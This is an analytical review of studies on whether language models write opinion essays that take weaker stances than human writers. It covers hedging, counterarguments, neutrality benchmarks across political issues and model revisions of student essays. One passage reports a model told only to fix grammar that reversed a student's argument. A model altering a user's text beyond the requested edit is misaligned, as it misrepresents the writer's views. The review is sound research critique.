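The diversity prompt included the statement that "real commentators on contested issues can disagree, sometimes sharply", and an instruction to vary the stance. It removed the lean almost exactly, with 49.6% of essays supporting the proposition. Strong stances rose only from 63.4% to 66.4%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the human writers. The models may still be able to write firmly, because the prompt didn't include an instruction to be decisive, and a set of essays that differ as much as possible ought to include some lukewarm ones.

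Kim and colleagues picked the most typical main argument from each model's essays on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Without the diversity prompt, all five models typically argued that Americans should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the neurotic pursuit of total sterility that social anxiety and marketing have encouraged. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Another wanted more hand washing, enforced if necessary, to save lives. One wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings, and one that religious purification is a search for the sacred. With the diversity prompt, four of the five models also made the case for hand washing, but only one made the argument about culture and only one the argument about religion.

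The models' shared position takes a side by answering yes to the question. But it first concedes the other side's best point (disease), and it opposes neurotic sterility, which hardly anyone defends. A judge could fairly label such an essay "strong", so a scale of stance strength misses some of the caution that readers notice.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. In a debate about Silicon Valley and Washington, all five models wrote that the technology industry was modernising government but threatening democratic accountability, and the summaries of their arguments all begin with "While". But the debate question was what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, so an essay that names a gain and a loss is answering the question. An LLM judge also wrote the summaries, so the "While" may come from the judge rather than the models.

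Human writers and models also differ in the kinds of reasons they give. Kim and colleagues found that human writers tended to support their case with a particular event or measure, such as Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes separated from traffic. The models more often relied on abstract principles and on what the paper calls hedged generalities. One of its examples, from a Gemini essay, begins "A global framework must guarantee surrogates comprehensive medical care". That sentence contains no hedge, and its "must" could count as a certainty marker. It seems cautious because it leaves out who would pay and which government would act, which counting words cannot detect.

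Firm essays by models also share more reasons with firm essays on the opposite side than human essays do. In 26 debates, Kim and colleagues compared strongly supportive with strongly opposed essays, using the diversity prompt for the models. On average, 12.7% of the supporting points in a pair of opposed model essays had a close match in the other essay, compared with 6.5% for pairs of human essays. In a debate on doping, one model essay supported legalisation because rich athletes can afford to evade the current tests, while another opposed it because rich countries would have better drugs. Such reasons don't commit a writer to much, because either side can use them.

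### From claim to proposal

In both publications, the models were more likely than the human writers to open with a thesis, add some support and finish with a proposal. If models avoided taking positions, one would expect their essays to get to the point slowly.

Kim and colleagues measured this by looking at which kind of paragraph follows each kind. The table gives the share of paragraphs of the first kind that are immediately followed by one of the second kind.

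| Paragraph and its successor | New York Times, humans | New York Times, models | Boston Review, humans | Boston Review, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support, then a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Concession, then a proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Rebuttal, then a proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
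| Rebuttal, then more rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

In both short and long essays, human writers spend longer supporting their case, and models move sooner to what someone should do about it. The other differences depend on length. In the short New York Times debates, a model was about twice as likely as a human writer to follow a concession with a proposal, but in the longer Boston Review essays the rates were close. Models extended their rebuttals less often than human writers in the short essays and much more often in the long ones. The short-essay pattern may be partly due to the 350-word limit, which leaves room for only a handful of paragraphs.

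The labels behind these percentages are unreliable. The judge exactly matched the human coders' agreed labels on only 51% of the paragraphs they checked. Identifying a transition correctly takes two correct labels in a row, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the errors were independent. But random errors tend to shrink differences between groups, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than two to one that appears in both publications.

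Telling a model whom to imitate changed its mix of paragraphs very little. In the New York Times debates, 71.5% of the human paragraphs consisted mainly of argument, and the rest explained, narrated or described something. For models that had a human writer's claim, background and tone, the share of argument was still 89.1%. They were less likely than a columnist to spend a paragraph on, for example, how a programme works or what happened to a neighbour.

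An essay can state its thesis early and end with a proposal without taking a firm stance. For example, it can open by saying that both safety and freedom matter and end by proposing a commission. This is probably why the models' essays could be more directly structured than the human writers' essays but less firm in their conclusions.

### Invited writers and a neutral brief

The editors of Room for Debate chose people who had something to argue. They had less reason to invite writers who thought both sides had a point, and those writers had less reason to accept. The 76% figure therefore describes a selected group of advocates and experts. If the editors had picked informed people at random, the share of strong stances could well have been lower, perhaps below the models' 63%.

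The models had no such reason to commit to a position. The default brief described the issue as contested and included instructions to engage with it directly and to ground the essay in evidence and reasoning, but no instruction to take a side. The instruction to draw on what "a thoughtful, well-informed person" would have known on the date of the debate may also have encouraged a measured tone. An editor who commissions an opinion piece normally asks what the writer thinks, and a model might write a firmer essay if asked the same.

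The judge's stance labels may also be unreliable. A human coder checked only 20 of them and agreed with 70%, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The result depends mainly on the line between "weak" and "strong", where two readers are likely to differ. If the judge made random mistakes at the same rate for both groups, the real gap would be larger than the measured one. But the judge may have labelled the models' essays as less committed than they were because of their even tone, despite instructions to ignore tone, which would have inflated the gap. People could settle this by labelling a few hundred essays without knowing who wrote them.

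The models' essays probably take less firm positions than invited debaters do when the prompt doesn't ask for a firm position. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the models and how much from the invitation. Training may play a part, since Kim and colleagues report that reward models tend to give higher scores to more common arguments.

### British opinion pieces

Thorold's master's thesis, *Can machines write opinion pieces like humans?* (2025), compared 100 opinion pieces from British newspapers with 100 that GPT-4 wrote for the study. All were between 500 and 1,000 words long. She examined pronouns and modal verbs, so her results do not show how many of the pieces took a side.

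The newspaper writers used "I" and "you" more than twice as often as GPT-4. The gap seems smaller than in Jiang and Hyland's study, where GPT-4 almost never wrote "I". This supports the suspicion that the academic prompt in that study was partly responsible for the larger gap.

GPT-4 relied heavily on the "we" that includes the reader. Savoy (2024) found the same excess in speeches by ChatGPT 3.5 when he compared them with State of the Union addresses by American presidents from Reagan to Obama, where "we" would already be expected to be common. The word lets writers sound engaged without setting themselves apart from anyone. For example, a reader has less to disagree with in "we all want better buses" than in "I think we should scrap the fare."

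The newspaper writers preferred "will" and "would", and GPT-4 preferred "can", "might" and "must". GPT-4's lower use of "would" matches Jiang and Hyland's count. The words it preferred don't all express the same degree of certainty, since "might" is a hedge and "must" can be a certainty marker. The newspaper writers seem to have been bolder, at least in their predictions, because "The ban will eliminate jobs" is a riskier claim than "The ban might eliminate jobs".

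Thorold also noticed fixed sequences in GPT-4's pieces that she did not find in the human ones: questions beginning with "can we", and "we must" repeated towards the end. This fits the finding that newer models move quickly to a proposal. A closing "we must" sounds decisive, but its firmness depends on the verb that follows. "We must find the right balance", unlike "we must abolish the fare", avoids taking a side.

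### Imitations of a television panel

Question Time is a BBC programme in which a panel of politicians and other public figures answers audience questions. For *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked it to answer as that person in a conversational tone, using about 200 words.

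Phrases such as "I think" and "in my opinion" were common in the real answers and rare in the imitations, with an effect size of r = 0.87. The calculation ranks each pair of real answer and imitation by the size of the difference in their use of these phrases. The effect size is the share of the rank total from pairs where the real answer has more of them, minus the share from pairs where the imitation has more. At r = 0.87, pairs where the real answer has more make up about 93.5% of the total. The result agrees with the student comparisons.

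Modals showed no significant difference, but as in the same group's 2023 study of student essays, the category mixes hedges with certainty markers.

Herbold and colleagues find the lack of "I think" unsurprising, because the phrase signals a stance and they would not expect a language model to have much of one. Their check of the answers makes this explanation doubtful. Of the 50 pairs they read, all of which viewers had judged to differ in content, 29 had both the panellist and GPT-4 Turbo taking a stance, and in 13 of those the stances differed. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently express a position without labelling it as an opinion. A simpler explanation is that the panellists were speaking live, and people often say "I think" while they work out the rest of a sentence.

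The same check found that panellists dodged questions more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. In 14 of the 50 pairs, only the panellist dodged the question, and in two, only GPT-4 Turbo did. Such pairs are probably over-represented in the sample, because dodging makes two answers differ. If the pairs that viewers did not judge to be different contained no dodges, panellists would have dodged about 14% of all the questions and GPT-4 Turbo about 2%. Half of the panel members were politicians, who have good reasons to avoid some questions. Those reasons did not apply to GPT-4 Turbo, and its prompt included two instructions to answer only the question.

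GPT-4 Turbo had the identity, and usually the party, of each person whose views it was supposed to express, so its imitations are weak evidence of how firmly a model argues in its own name. Tone may be harder to copy than position. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compared posts by politicians, including Donald Trump, with imitations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The imitations were more positive in tone and lacked the sharp criticism of political argument. This difference doesn't show that they took weaker positions, because a cheerful post can still take a firm side.

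### The missing columnists

These people are not necessarily columnists, who have to produce a firm opinion every week for the same readers. Room for Debate relied on invited contributors, and journalists made up only 14% of the Question Time panelists. No published study appears to have compared the stance strength of regular newspaper columnists with that of language models.

In the closest study, *The anthropomorphic pursuit of AI-generated journalistic texts*, González-Arias, Chatzikoumi and López-García compared four opinion pieces and four editorials from the Spanish newspapers El País and El Mundo with six texts they requested from ChatGPT and Gemini. Some of their prompts explicitly asked for subjective features. They concluded that the tools can reproduce the surface markers of subjectivity but struggle to fit them to the situation. This is plausible because columnists write from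 a known position at a known moment, but eight newspaper texts are too few to estimate any rates.

Larger newspaper studies measure features such as sentiment and grammar rather than hedging or balance. In *Echoes of Automation* (2025), Ansari, Zhang and colleagues collected about 16,800 opinion articles from 25 news outlets and compared some 600 paragraphs that a detection program had confidently classed as human or machine-written. Scores for subjectivity and for positive or negative sentiment did not differ significantly between the two groups. Neither score shows whether a writer takes a side. "I feel torn", for example, is highly subjective but takes no side. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) examines grammar in news text, not opinion writing.

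Published articles are also poor evidence of how a model ends an essay. In the opinion articles that Ansari and colleagues classed as machine-written, the sentences most likely to come from a model were in the first 40% of the text, and the least likely were in the last fifth. They infer that writers who use a model tend to write the conclusion themselves. If so, a firm ending in such an article may be the human writer's work.

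Newspaper columns are also becoming less reliable as samples of human writing. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and it flagged about 9% as partly or wholly machine-written. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that opinion sections are affected too. The New York Times debates avoid this problem because they ended in 2018. Comparisons between models and columnists would be more reliable if they used columns published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

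## Do models give more room to the other side's arguments?

People who find chat models evasive often point to the part of an essay that presents the opposing case. Researchers have counted how often students write about opposing arguments, but a comparable count for language models is hard to find.

A writer can use "on the other hand" to report a counterargument, concede it or answer it. Suppose an essay argues that a city should make its buses free. The writer could report a counterargument by writing, "Opponents say that a city without fare income would have to cut its night buses." To concede it, the writer could say, "A city without fare income would have to cut some of its night buses." To answer it, the writer could say, "A city without fare income could keep its night buses by raising parking charges."

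Writers accept part of the other side's argument only when they concede a point. A writer who reports an objection hasn't accepted it, and a writer who answers it is still arguing for free buses. Some answers also concede the objection but argue that something else matters more, as in "We would lose two night routes, but letting every family travel matters more." A coder who gives that sentence a single label will miss either the concession or the answer.

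Researchers also use "rebuttal" to mean different things. For Kim and colleagues, it is the writer's reply to an opposing argument. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), it is the opposing argument, and the reply is a "refutation". The marking scheme in *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) uses "rebuttal" even for an essay that only acknowledges another point of view. A high rate of rebuttals could therefore mean that writers often defend their own side or that they often bring up the other one.

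The same marking scheme has four levels. An essay is "poor" if it ignores the other side, "developing" if it only mentions another view, and "proficient" if it also gives reasons for that view. Only an "excellent" essay has to explain why the other view is wrong or unconvincing, so a student can earn the second-highest mark without answering the counterargument.

### How often people mention the other side

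In the best available count, most student essays contain no opposing argument. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays*, used 402 student essays in which coders had marked every argument as supporting or opposing the writer's position. They found at least one opposing argument in 151 essays (37.6%), with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

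The labels are fairly reliable. Three coders independently marked 80 of the essays and agreed 90% of the time on whether an essay contained an opposing argument, with a kappa of 0.79. That is well above the kappa for Kim and colleagues' LLM judge on paragraph roles.

Stab and Gurevych's figure doesn't show how many of the 151 essays answered the opposing argument, so it is a baseline only for mentioning the other side. It also depends on the assignment, since students told to "discuss both views" will mention both. Younger writers may mention the other side less often. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) describes counterarguments as "rather sparse" in its school essays, of which there are about 1,300, judging by the published averages.

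People writing online without an assignment mention the other side less often than Stab and Gurevych's students did. In the 2016 study of web discourse, which includes blog and forum posts, 85% of documents considered no opposing side. Another 8% took a side and presented an opposing argument, and roughly half of those (4% of all documents) answered it. The remaining 4% were neutral overall and gave arguments for both sides.

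The gap between students and web writers probably reflects teaching. Stab and Gurevych note that American school standards require students to explain how their position relates to opposing arguments, and they cite research in which students wrote better essays when guided to include such arguments. They describe omitting opposing arguments as a common mistake, known as myside bias. A model that mentioned the other side in, say, 60% of its essays would differ from the average student by doing what teachers ask students to do.

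Stab and Gurevych tried to detect opposing arguments with a simple rule that flags any essay containing "Admittedly" or "argue that". It was right for 71% of essays, compared with 62% for labelling every essay as having no opposing argument. A trained program using many more features reached 76%. It missed 29 essays every time because their opposing arguments had no signal word, and it wrongly flagged 14 others every time, mostly because they used words like "but" for another purpose. A program that relies on signal words would bias comparisons between human and model essays, because it would find more counterarguments in whichever group introduces them more explicitly.

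### What researchers have measured in model essays

*A comparative analysis of syntactic complexity in argumentative essays from rhetorical perspective* (Liu and Liu, 2025) coded the structure of essays but not their counterarguments. It compared 73 essays by American students, who were native English speakers, with 73 by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. All the essays discussed whether to ban smoking in restaurants and had a limit of 300 words. Two writing teachers divided each essay into a thesis, an argument and a conclusion, using a scheme from Hyland.

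| Part of the essay | GPT-4o mini | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 100% | 82.2% |
| Argument | 100% | 100% |
| Conclusion | 100% | 79.5% |

In this scheme, a conclusion pulls the discussion together and affirms the thesis. If the teachers applied that definition strictly, all of GPT-4o mini's essays ended by affirming their main claim, while 15 of the students' essays did not. We would expect the opposite if models tended to avoid taking sides, as critics complain. But the prompt told the model to choose a stance, and the students had a time limit, so some of them may not have finished.

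This scheme counts both an objection and the reply to it as "argument", so the 100% in that row doesn't show whether the essays raised objections. Liu and Liu's grammatical counts give indirect evidence about concessions in the conclusions. GPT-4o mini used about one dependent clause for every eight main clauses there, while the students used more than one for every main clause. A concession such as "although some restaurants will lose customers" is a dependent clause, so the model's conclusions can't have contained many of that kind. They could still have included "despite some lost business", which isn't a clause, or a concession in a sentence of its own. The students' higher figure doesn't show that they conceded more, because "I think that smoking is harmful" also contains a dependent clause.

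Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, came closer to counting opposing arguments directly. They had a language model extract the claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and replies from 1,375 human essays and 1,000 machine-written ones on two topics. They concluded that the machine-written essays were about as complex in structure as the human ones, but that their main claims were much less original.

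Essays with similar complexity can have different numbers of counterarguments. Inoshita and colleagues combined twelve features of each essay, including whether it had a counterargument and how many counterarguments had replies, into a score for how unusual its structure was. An essay could score highly because it had many counterarguments or, if most of the others had some, because it had none. They also rated depth of reasoning from one to three. An essay got the top rating if it contained either evidence or both a counterargument and a reply, so a one-sided essay with a single statistic could be rated the same as one that raised an objection and replied to it.

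Their count of answered counterarguments may also be too high. When the language model didn't match replies to counterarguments, they used the number of counterarguments or the number of replies, whichever was smaller, as the number answered. An essay with two counterarguments and two replies to just one of them would then count as having answered both.

*Assessing Good, Bad and Ugly Arguments Generated by ChatGPT* (Rocha, Silveira and colleagues, 2024) also uses hand-labelled essays, on 84 false or contradictory themes such as the influence of the jazz musician Miles Davis on Mozart. ChatGPT wrote one essay on each theme as a student and another as a professor correcting the first. An annotator marked which statements supported or attacked others. Half of the 168 essays were written to attack an argument, and ChatGPT sometimes contradicted its own main claim, which also counted as an attack.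 The number of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT raises opposing arguments in an ordinary essay.

Other studies explicitly asked models for counterarguments. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) had models argue against Reddit posts, and Bakhshi requested opinion essays that acknowledged a counterargument. These studies can show how well models handle opposing arguments, but not how often they raise them unprompted.

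A direct comparison could be small. If coders labelled 150 model essays on varied questions the way Stab and Gurevych's coders labelled student essays, they could distinguish a rate above about 47% or below about 29% from the students' 38%. The models would need the same assignments as the students, because instructions to be persuasive and instructions to discuss both views would give very different rates. Until someone does this, the claim that models mention the other side more often than students do is plausible but unmeasured.

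### Why a counterargument doesn't make an essay neutral

A writer with a firm opinion often has a good reason to mention the other side. In the 2016 study of web discourse, documents that took a side and raised an objection were about twice as common as neutral documents that argued for both sides. The study quotes the researchers Mercier and Sperber, who argue that people trying to convince others ignore opposing evidence unless they expect to have to rebut it. By that account, a counterargument section is often a sign that the writer expects to be challenged.

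Researchers have tested whether including opposing arguments makes a message more persuasive. In a typical experiment, some people read a one-sided message, which omits those arguments, and others read a two-sided message, which includes them. The researchers then compare how persuaded each group was. Daniel O'Keefe combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports the averages for two-sided messages that reply to the opposing arguments and for those that don't. O'Keefe and Hoeken later reanalysed all 107 results together in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021).

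| Two-sided message compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|---|
| With a reply to the opposing argument | 42 | +0.08 |
| Without a reply | 65 | −0.05 |
| Both kinds together | 107 | −0.002 |

Here r is a correlation, and a positive value means that the two-sided message persuaded people more. Two-sided messages are slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answer the other side's arguments, and slightly less persuasive when they don't. These effects cancel out in the combined figure, so a researcher who recorded only whether a message mentioned the other side would conclude that mentioning it makes no difference.

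These effects are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken suggest imagining a persuasiveness scale that works like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, an r of 0.10 would be worth three points. By the same conversion, a message that raises opposing arguments and answers them scores about two and a half points higher than a one-sided message, while one that raises them without answering scores about one and a half points lower.

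Writers also can't count on two-sided messages to be more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that a new study of them could plausibly find any effect between −0.28 and +0.27. Part of that range comes from mixing messages that reply to the opposing arguments with messages that don't. But when they split the studies of thirty different message choices by a single condition, such as the type of audience or message, 90 of the 93 ranges still included both positive and negative effects. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports a more encouraging result. Across the 17 messages it tested, two-sided messages with a reply were consistently the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then two-sided messages without a reply.

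A committed advocate has some reason to raise an objection and answer it, so a model essay that does this is following ordinary persuasive practice. Raising an objection without answering it is a better sign of weak commitment, because on average it weakens the writer's case. It is still not proof, since the effect is small and a writer may leave an objection unanswered because it is true.

### Unanswered concessions near the end

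The effect of a concession also depends on where it appears. Stab and Gurevych point out that introductions often describe the controversy without contributing to the writer's argument. "Some residents want free buses and others worry about the cost" is normal at the start of an essay that goes on to argue for free buses. The same sentence in the last paragraph can leave the reader unsure which side the writer is on.

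Two essays on free buses could each devote 80 words to the loss of night services. One concedes the loss in its second paragraph, shows how parking charges could prevent it, and ends by calling for fares to be abolished. The other makes its case for free travel first, concedes the loss in the next-to-last paragraph, and ends by asking the council to weigh both concerns. Counting the counterarguments, or the words in them, would give the same result for both essays, even though only the second ends without taking a side.

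In 17 experiments that O'Keefe reviewed, messages that stated their conclusion outright persuaded people more than messages that left it out, with an average r of about 0.10. Messages with more specific recommendations had a similar advantage over those with general ones. A writer trying to persuade readers would therefore have little reason to end with an unanswered objection and a vague call for balance.

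The charge of fence-sitting would be well supported if models left concessions unanswered near the end of their essays more often than people do. Kim and colleagues found that models writing short essays move from support to a proposal more than twice as often as human writers, but this doesn't show whether they leave objections unanswered. Even a proposal that comes straight after a concession may or may not answer it. "The city would lose some night buses. It should pay for them with parking charges" answers the concession, but it would go unanswered if the second sentence were "It should balance access against cost." A coder would have to read the proposal to tell the difference. They would also have to check whether the essay still recommends something, because an essay can leave a concession unanswered and still take a side, as in the final sentence "The city will lose some night buses,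 and it should abolish the fare anyway."

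## How often do essays end without taking a side, and what does it depend on?

Published estimates of how often models write text that takes no side vary widely. In the New York Times debates, 9.4% of the models' essays were neutral, while in a Swedish study from September 2026, one GPT model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of 107 political propositions. The studies used different models, questions and kinds of text, and defined neutrality differently, so both results may be accurate.

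Most of this research labels whole texts rather than endings, so a "neutral" label is only a rough sign of a balanced conclusion. For example, an essay might give four arguments for free buses and four against, then recommend free buses in its last sentence. That essay takes a side, but a judge that weighs up the arguments could still label it neutral.

### People who let a model write for them

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five of them, picked at random, wrote without a model. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini in a chat window as much or as little as they liked.

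The researchers then split the 55 people by how they had used the model. They classed 28 as light users, who reported that the model had written less than 40% of their essay and whose chat records were consistent with this. Light users typically asked for information or advice, while heavy users let the model write much or all of the text. With GPT-4o as the judge, neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the group without a model.

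The 68.9% figure is the relative increase in the share of neutral essays among heavy users, so it could describe a rise from 10% to 17% or from 42% to 71%. The paper's text doesn't give the shares themselves, but its other statistics allow a rough estimate. The significance test has 69 degrees of freedom, which implies 71 essays, about 26 by heavy users and 45 by people who didn't use a model. If the test compared neutral essays with all others, its t-value of 2.439 fits neutral shares of about 42% without a model and 72% with heavy use.

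About 19 of 45 essays in one group were neutral, compared with 18 or 19 of 26 in the other. The relative increase is 64% if the second count is 18 and 73% if it is 19, so one essay changes the headline figure by nine percentage points.

The paper also gives two different p-values for the result. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if heavy use made no difference. The chart caption gives 0.017, which matches the t-value, and the main text gives "p < 0.036". Both are below the usual 5% threshold, so the result is statistically significant either way, but the exact strength of the evidence is uncertain.

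A bigger problem is that participants chose how much to use the model, even though access to it was assigned at random. Someone with a firm opinion about money has a reason to write the essay personally, while someone who has never thought about it may be happy to let the model write it. The heavy users might therefore have written more neutral essays than the others even without a model.

Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The paper's text doesn't report that comparison, but the estimated shares allow a rough estimate. If light users were neutral as often as people without a model, about 57% of everyone with access would have written neutral essays, compared with 42% of those without. In groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

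Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that essays written with heavy use of a model failed to convey people's actual opinions. Heavy users' ratings give this some support. They rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people without a model did, though they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. But the questionnaire before the essay covered attitudes to AI and writing habits, not views on money and happiness, so we don't know how many heavy users had an opinion on the topic before they wrote.

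The question is easy to answer with a middle position, which the judge could label as neutral. If the estimate of 42% is roughly right, people writing alone were neutral about six times as often as the invited writers in the New York Times debates. We can't infer from one question of this kind how often essays on free buses or nuclear power would be neutral.

### When a model edits a finished essay

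The same paper contains evidence against a general drift towards neutrality. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that university students had written for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The revisions tended to move towards support for the cars.

One student's essay about cars set out the arguments on each side, then said that "both sides make valid points" but the benefits of the cars were greater. Asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini removed the remark about both sides and wrote that "a careful assessment" favoured the cars. The edit made the essay firmer, though the student had already taken a side.

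Another student had concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku was supposed to fix the grammar, but its revision dropped the "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the argument now contradicts itself.

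A third example fits the usual complaint better. When Gemini expanded a cheerful opening that compared self-driving cars to *Back to the Future*, it cut the joke and added that widespread use of the cars "presents a complex dual potential".

The researchers selected these examples, and the paper gives no count of how many of the 86 essays changed sides or became neutral. In the main version of the experiment, the models also received an expert's comments on each student's draft. Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so they could have led a model to change an argument. All the essays are about self-driving cars, so the edits may reflect a favourable view of that technology more than a general habit of committing to a side.

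Still, the examples suggest that whether an essay takes a side depends partly on what the model is given. If it gets only a question, it has to choose a position or write without one. A finished essay already contains a position, which the model may state more clearly, obscure or change.

### Measuring neutrality across hundreds of issues

To learn how often models write neutral text in general, researchers need to test many issues and many ways of asking. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *IssueBench*, from real user requests. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations with chat models, and used filters and an LLM judge to find the ones about political issues. They then grouped these messages by topic and drew 212 issues, such as marijuana legalisation, from the groups.

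Separately, they collected the requests for help with writing and had four graduate students replace the topic of each with a blank. This produced 3,916 templates, such as "Write a blog about ___". The students kept spelling mistakes and odd phrasing because real users write that way. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their tests, filling each blank with each issue to create prompts that resemble real requests.

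Each issue comes in three versions. The neutral version just names it ("capitalism"), and the other two add that it is good or bad. A judge sorts each response into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. "Mostly" means the text clearly leans one way but mentions something on the other side. "Neutral" covers texts that are roughly balanced or only describe the issue.

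The researchers tested ten models in November 2024 and July 2025. Depending on the model, at least half of the responses to the neutral version of the prompt were neutral on 55 to 78 of the 212 issues (26% to 37%). GPT-4o mini was neutral by this measure on 69 issues and leaned clearly one way on 111. On the remaining 32, no category reached half. So on these prompts, taking a side was more common than staying neutral, even though nobody had asked for a side.

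Hardly anyone would want a balanced essay on some of those 111 issues, such as domestic violence, racism and the Holocaust. But Röttger and colleagues count only 25 issues that concern crime or hateful ideology. Even if GPT-4o mini leaned one way on all 25, 86 of the 111 would concern other subjects.

The labels distinguish the sides fairly well. Two human coders disagreed on only 14 of 500 responses. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro F1 score of 0.77 against the human labels, where 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.88 when the "only" and "mostly" categories were merged, and it almost never confused support with opposition.

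The way researchers build the prompts can also change the answer. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) extends this test to tasks other than help with writing, and reports that prompts written entirely by a language model give more accurate estimates of stance than templates with a blank.

### Which model writes the text

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They took 97 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", from three popular online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They translated 77 of the writing templates into Swedish and sent every combination to six current models. The table shows how many of the 107 propositions got the same kind of response on at least half of the 77 templates when the prompt was neutral.

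| Model | Neutral | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 48 |

GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 72% of the propositions, and Grok's on 8%. No model's texts mostly opposed any proposition, and none were mostly refusals.

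These figures count propositions, not texts. A proposition counts as neutral if at least half of the texts about it were neutral, so GPT's share of neutral texts could be from 36% to 86%, and Claude's from 14% to 64%. GPT very probably wrote more neutral texts than Claude, but not necessarily two and a half times as many.

In the older English test, the models had been much closer together. Three developers appear in both studies, with different models.

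| Developer | Neutral majority, 212 English issues (2024–25 models) | Neutral majority, 107 Swedish propositions (2026 models) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 72% |
| xAI (Grok) | 37% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 30% | 10% |

Grok 3 mini had the most neutral majorities of the ten models in the English test, and Grok 4.3 had the fewest of the six in the Swedish test. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the language, issues, templates and judge all changed. But if these changes had only made neutral text more or less common overall, the figures for all three developers should have moved in the same direction. The figure rose for OpenAI and fell for the other two, so differences between the models probably explain part of the change. Any claim that chatbots in general, or one company's chatbots, are neutral needs to specify the model and the date.

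The Swedish results are preliminary because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned all the labels, and Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 responses for human coders but not finished checking them. The same model did well on English texts in Röttger and colleagues' tests, but those tests don't show how well it labels Swedish ones.

The responses were also limited to about 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too few for one template that asks for 1,000 words. The researchers kept texts that were cut off at the limit, so the judge may not have seen the conclusions of some longer texts. An essay that weighs both sides and decides at the end would look neutral if it was cut off early, and one that gives all the advantages before the drawbacks would look one-sided.

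### The topic and its wording

In the English test, GPT-4o mini's texts were most consistently neutral about American Democrats and Republicans, the ethics of abortion, the ethics of genetic engineering, and the effects of social media and AI on society. They were most consistently positive about gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, cutting carbon emissions, and gender-inclusive language.

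Controversy can't be the whole explanation, because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, Americans disagree about gender-inclusive language and carbon emissions as well as abortion. The wording of the topics may also matter. "The ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI" name a subject without proposing anything, so it is natural to respond by setting out several views. "The reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal, and a writer who explains the goal can easily end up explaining why people pursue it. To separate the effects of topic and wording, someone would have to test the same issue in both forms, such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the legalisation of abortion".

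The wording of the prompts in the Swedish study may have pushed models towards support. The study's English example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a writer given that request will probably argue for the euro. If the Swedish prompts were phrased in the same way, Grok's 50 propositions with only favourable text may largely show that it followed the prompt, and GPT's neutral texts are the more surprising result.

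This would also help to explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 propositions, even though the propositions point in different political directions, including leaving the European Union, higher taxes on the rich, lower taxes in general and prison sentences for children. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading the lack of opposition as political support, since it may come from the wording and choice of propositions. One item on the list is actually a question, "How does AI affect society?", and a neutral text is the only sensible answer to it.

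A model may take a side on some issues and stay neutral on others, and which ones depends partly on who developed it. In the English test, the two issues on which models differed most both concerned Chinese politics. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5, both from Chinese companies, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models clearly leaned against the restrictions.

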